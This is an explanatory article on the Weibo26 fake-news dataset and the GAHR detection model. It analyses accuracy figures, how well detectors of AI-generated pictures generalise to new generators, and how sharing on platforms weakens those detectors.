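One post in Weibo26 accurately reports that students in Tai'an, a city in Shandong province, have taken part-time jobs as "climbing companions" for visitors to Mount Tai. Another post, which is false, describes a lorry fire in the village of Bankeng that supposedly killed two people. Both posts use generated pictures, so correctly detecting that the pictures are generated does not show which story is true.

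The totals set a limit on how well such a detector could judge truth. Suppose it recognises generated text and pictures perfectly, and a newsroom treats everything it flags as false. It would flag 9,571 posts, but the whole collection contains only 5,681 false ones. At least 3,890 of the flagged posts must therefore be true, and accuracy can't exceed

1 − 3,890 / 15,154 = 74 percent

Every native false post lowers the figure further, since the detector would classify the post as true. The researchers chose the mix of posts, so the figure doesn't measure how often generated pictures accompany true stories on Weibo.

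The labels also depend on what "true" refers to. Shen and colleagues count the Mount Tai post as true because its text is accurate and the picture fits it, but under MediaEval's definition it would be fake, like the Maduro post.

### How the model combines its evidence

The team's own model is called Generativity-Aware Hierarchical Reasoning, or GAHR. It makes an overall judgement of the post and then corrects it using details:

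1. Three pretrained networks describe the post. RoBERTa reads the text, DINOv2 processes the picture, and CLIP describes both in a form that allows comparison.
2. An attention mechanism uses the text to select relevant parts of the picture, and the picture to select relevant parts of the text. From the result the model calculates an overall score, *z*(global).
3. The model looks again at individual words and patches of the picture, and at how well they match. This gives a correction, *z*(local).
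4. A gate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction to apply:

*z* = *z*(global) + *γ* × *z*(local)

A standard function turns *z* into a probability that the post is false. If the overall score is −0.4, that probability is 40 percent and the model would classify the post as true. A correction of 1.6 with a gate of 0.5 raises the score to 0.4 and the probability to 60 percent, so the model would classify the post as false.

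GAHR can also learn to predict whether the text and the picture are AI-generated. Training then minimises the error in predicting truth plus a weighted error in predicting generation, so both tasks shape the same features. The team left this part out of the main comparison because the competing models had no generation labels to learn from.

### Accuracy on three Weibo collections

Shen and colleagues retrained eight earlier models and tested them alongside GAHR. The table includes three of them. MIMoE-FND combines several small networks, each suited to a different relationship between text and picture. The first row is calculated from the number of true and false posts in each collection.

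| Model | 2017 collection | Weibo21 | Weibo26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 50% | 51% | 63% |
| MVAE (2019) | 89.7% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| DAMMFND (2025) | 94.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| MIMoE-FND (2025) | 95.1% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| GAHR (2026) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 91.0% |

GAHR scored ten points higher than MVAE on the same Weibo26 test posts, which is real progress. Its 1.5-point lead over MIMoE-FND is less certain, because each model's accuracy varied by about that much between training runs.

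The columns are harder to compare with one another. Shen and colleagues kept the 2017 collection's official split, which may not separate events, and made their own event clusters for the other two. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (2025), which introduced MIMoE-FND, notes that Weibo21 has no official split and uses a 9:1 split, following an earlier paper. Weibo21 scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

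GAHR's precision on Weibo26 also looks too high. The model caught 91.4 percent of the false posts and passed 90.7 percent of the true ones, so its accuracy is about 91 percent regardless of the share of false posts in the test set. Its precision does depend on that share, and would be 0.855 if 37.5 percent of the test posts were false, as in the whole collection. The published figure of 0.895 would require a test set with 46 percent false posts.

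### What the picture contributes

To see how much each half of a post matters, the researchers removed the text or the picture from GAHR and trained it again:

| Input | Weibo21 | Weibo26 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 85.8% | 64.1% |
| Text only | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Both | 92.7% | 91.0% |

On Weibo21, the picture alone is almost as useful as the text, but on Weibo26 a picture-only model is less than two percentage points more accurate than always answering "true". It rates a random false post as more likely to be false than a random true one 68 percent of the time, which is better than chance but of little use to a journalist.

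The way Weibo26 was built probably explains much of the difference. In the posts with generated text, every picture comes from a true report, whether the new text kept the facts or changed them, so the picture gives no clue to the label, much as in VERITE's pairs. In the posts with generated pictures, the same six generators illustrated both true and false stories. True and false pictures can differ in source and style, as they do in older collections, only in the native posts, which make up 37 percent of Weibo26. If accuracy were 86 percent on the native posts, as on Weibo21, and 51 percent on the rest, the overall figure would be 64 percent.

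This is only a calculation, because the paper does not report the picture-only model's accuracy for each type of post. Testing the model on native posts alone would settle the question, though a high score could still reflect where the pictures came from.

The text-only result is also somewhat suspect. When a language model moves a true story to another city or doubles a number, the false sentence reads as well as the true one. A detector without access to outside facts should be unable to spot many of these changes, yet this one classified 88.8 percent of all the posts correctly. It may recognise familiar rumours, such as the claim in Weibo26 that sweeteners raise blood sugar. It may also have learned how the two language models write when asked to introduce an error, which would not help it detect lies written by people.

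GAHR's mistakes fit this reading. It rejected a true story, with model-written text, about thieves stealing brass taps from public places in Japan. It accepted a false claim, with a plausible generated picture, that a museum in Zibo had authorised a popular photo spot. Shen and colleagues attribute such errors to the difference between a coherent post and a true one.

When the team added the generation labels to training, accuracy rose for all six types of post, and most for the false ones. This gain may result from how the dataset was built. The researchers decided how many posts went into each of the three rows of the first table, and if false posts are more common in one row than in another, knowing a post's row helps to predict its label.

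### Recognising the six generators

Weibo26 can also be used to test detectors of generated pictures. NPR, which compares neighbouring pixels, reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and a version of GAHR that receives only the picture reached 99.4 percent. Always answering "not generated" would score about 72 percent. Generated text was harder to recognise. The best result was 82.1 percent, compared with about 65 percent for always answering "not generated".

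All the detectors were trained on Weibo26's training data. The split puts each event in either the training or the test data, but Shen and colleagues don't describe separating the generators this way, so images from all six were presumably in both. A detector could then score well by learning traits specific to those six generators. Training on five generators and testing on the sixth would be the equivalent of holding out an event.

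Dell'Anna and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own collection. They trained NPR on pictures from StyleGAN2 and SDXL, and it detected every new picture from those two generators. Among generators absent from training, it detected 86 percent of the pictures from FLUX.1, 55 percent from Stable Diffusion 3 and 2 percent from StyleGAN3. The detector built on CLIP detected at least 84 percent from every unfamiliar generator. The 94.4 percent on Weibo26 is therefore a poor guide to how NPR would do on a new generator, though other methods might lose little accuracy.

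New generators appear quickly. The six in Weibo26 date from 2023 and 2024. *AIGI-26* (2026) introduced a collection covering 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of flagged AI-generated pictures on X tended to rise after the release of popular tools such as GPT-4o's image generator and Google's Nano Banana Pro, neither of which is in Weibo26. They also found that detectors became steadily worse at telling generated pictures on X from authentic ones as the generators improved.

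The near-perfect 99.4 percent may simply reflect differences in the files' histories. Native pictures had been published online before the team collected them, so most had probably been compressed by a platform, while the generated ones went straight from the generator into the collection. Grommelt and colleagues showed that detectors can exploit this kind of difference, and Shen and colleagues don't mention matching the compression or size of the two groups. Uploading the generated pictures to Weibo and downloading them again would be an easy check.

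### Generated pictures after sharing

The researchers made Weibo26's generated posts for the dataset, using Chinese-language stories, so nobody had used them to deceive anyone. By contrast, somebody chose a picture like the one of Black River Hospital because it was convincing, thousands of users shared it, and there is no record of which program made it.

As the tests on StyleGAN2 faces showed, sharing alone can defeat NPR. The method depends on a trace that generators leave when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. In the crudest form of enlargement, each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 square of identical ones, with values such as 120, 120, 120 and 120. After recompression, the same square might read 121, 119, 120 and 122, and the pattern is gone. Dell'Anna and colleagues also measured the effect on two generator families that Weibo26 uses:

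| Pictures that NPR caught | Before upload | After Facebook | After Telegram | After X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, used in training | 100% | 21% | 32% | 62% |
| FLUX.1, not used in training | 86% | 3% | 5% | 18% |

*TextRich* (2026) found the same weakness with images from a newer generator, GPT-Image-2. NPR performed best of the detectors tested on these images, but JPEG compression severely reduced its performance.

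Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested detectors on pictures that had been through more than one platform. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures through services including WeChat, QQ, Facebook and X, between two and six times each. Five of the six existing image detectors in the Weibo26 comparison were also in this test:

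| Detector | Generated pictures caught on Weibo26 | Caught by Li and colleagues before sharing | Caught after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGrad | 75.9% | 51.0% | 18.9% |
| FreqNet | 77.3% | 76.1% | 4.5% |
| SAFE | 83.9% | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| UnivFD | 90.8% | 64.8% | 44.6% |
| NPR | 92.3% | 49.2% | 28.1% |

The Weibo26 column comes from different pictures and different training, so only the last two columns can be compared directly. SAFE caught nearly all the generated pictures before sharing and almost none after. Its accuracy on real pictures rose from 88 to 99 percent because it classified nearly every picture as real after sharing. But DRCT, a detector trained partly on pictures that a generator has redrawn, caught 93.5 percent of generated pictures before sharing and 92.8 percent after.

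People found shared pictures difficult as well. Volunteers who looked at scenes such as wars and disasters recognised 46 percent of generated pictures before they were shared and 23 percent afterwards. The second figure rose to 42 percent after the volunteers studied a few examples.

For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched news sites, fact-checks and social media for generated or edited pictures that had actually circulated, rather than using pictures made in a laboratory. They accepted a picture only with evidence of how somebody had made it, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. They combined the resulting 600 fabricated pictures with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, on which guessing scores 50 percent.

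| Type of detector | Average balanced accuracy | Fabricated pictures caught | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 58.0% | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Six specialised multimodal models | 60.4% | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general-purpose multimodal models | 73.1% | 51.9% | 5.6% |

One visual detector that averaged 95 percent on eight other benchmarks reached 60.6 percent on Weibo26. Part of the difficulty is that some edits are small and leave most of the picture genuine. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a fire hazard had been cleared. The dataset also overrepresents fabrications that have been documented, so the results may not hold for those that nobody has exposed.

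The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 79.2 percent. It detected 60 percent of the fabricated pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of the photographs. The general-purpose models' success depends partly on clues around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped captions, watermarks and other surrounding material out of 126 of the fabricated pictures, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate on them fell from 62 to 34 percent.

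General-purpose models also use information about the event. Kimi-K3 correctly classified a generated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, partly because the real sign had survived the fire. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right. The sign's survival is good evidence against the picture, but nobody can know about it while the fire is still burning.
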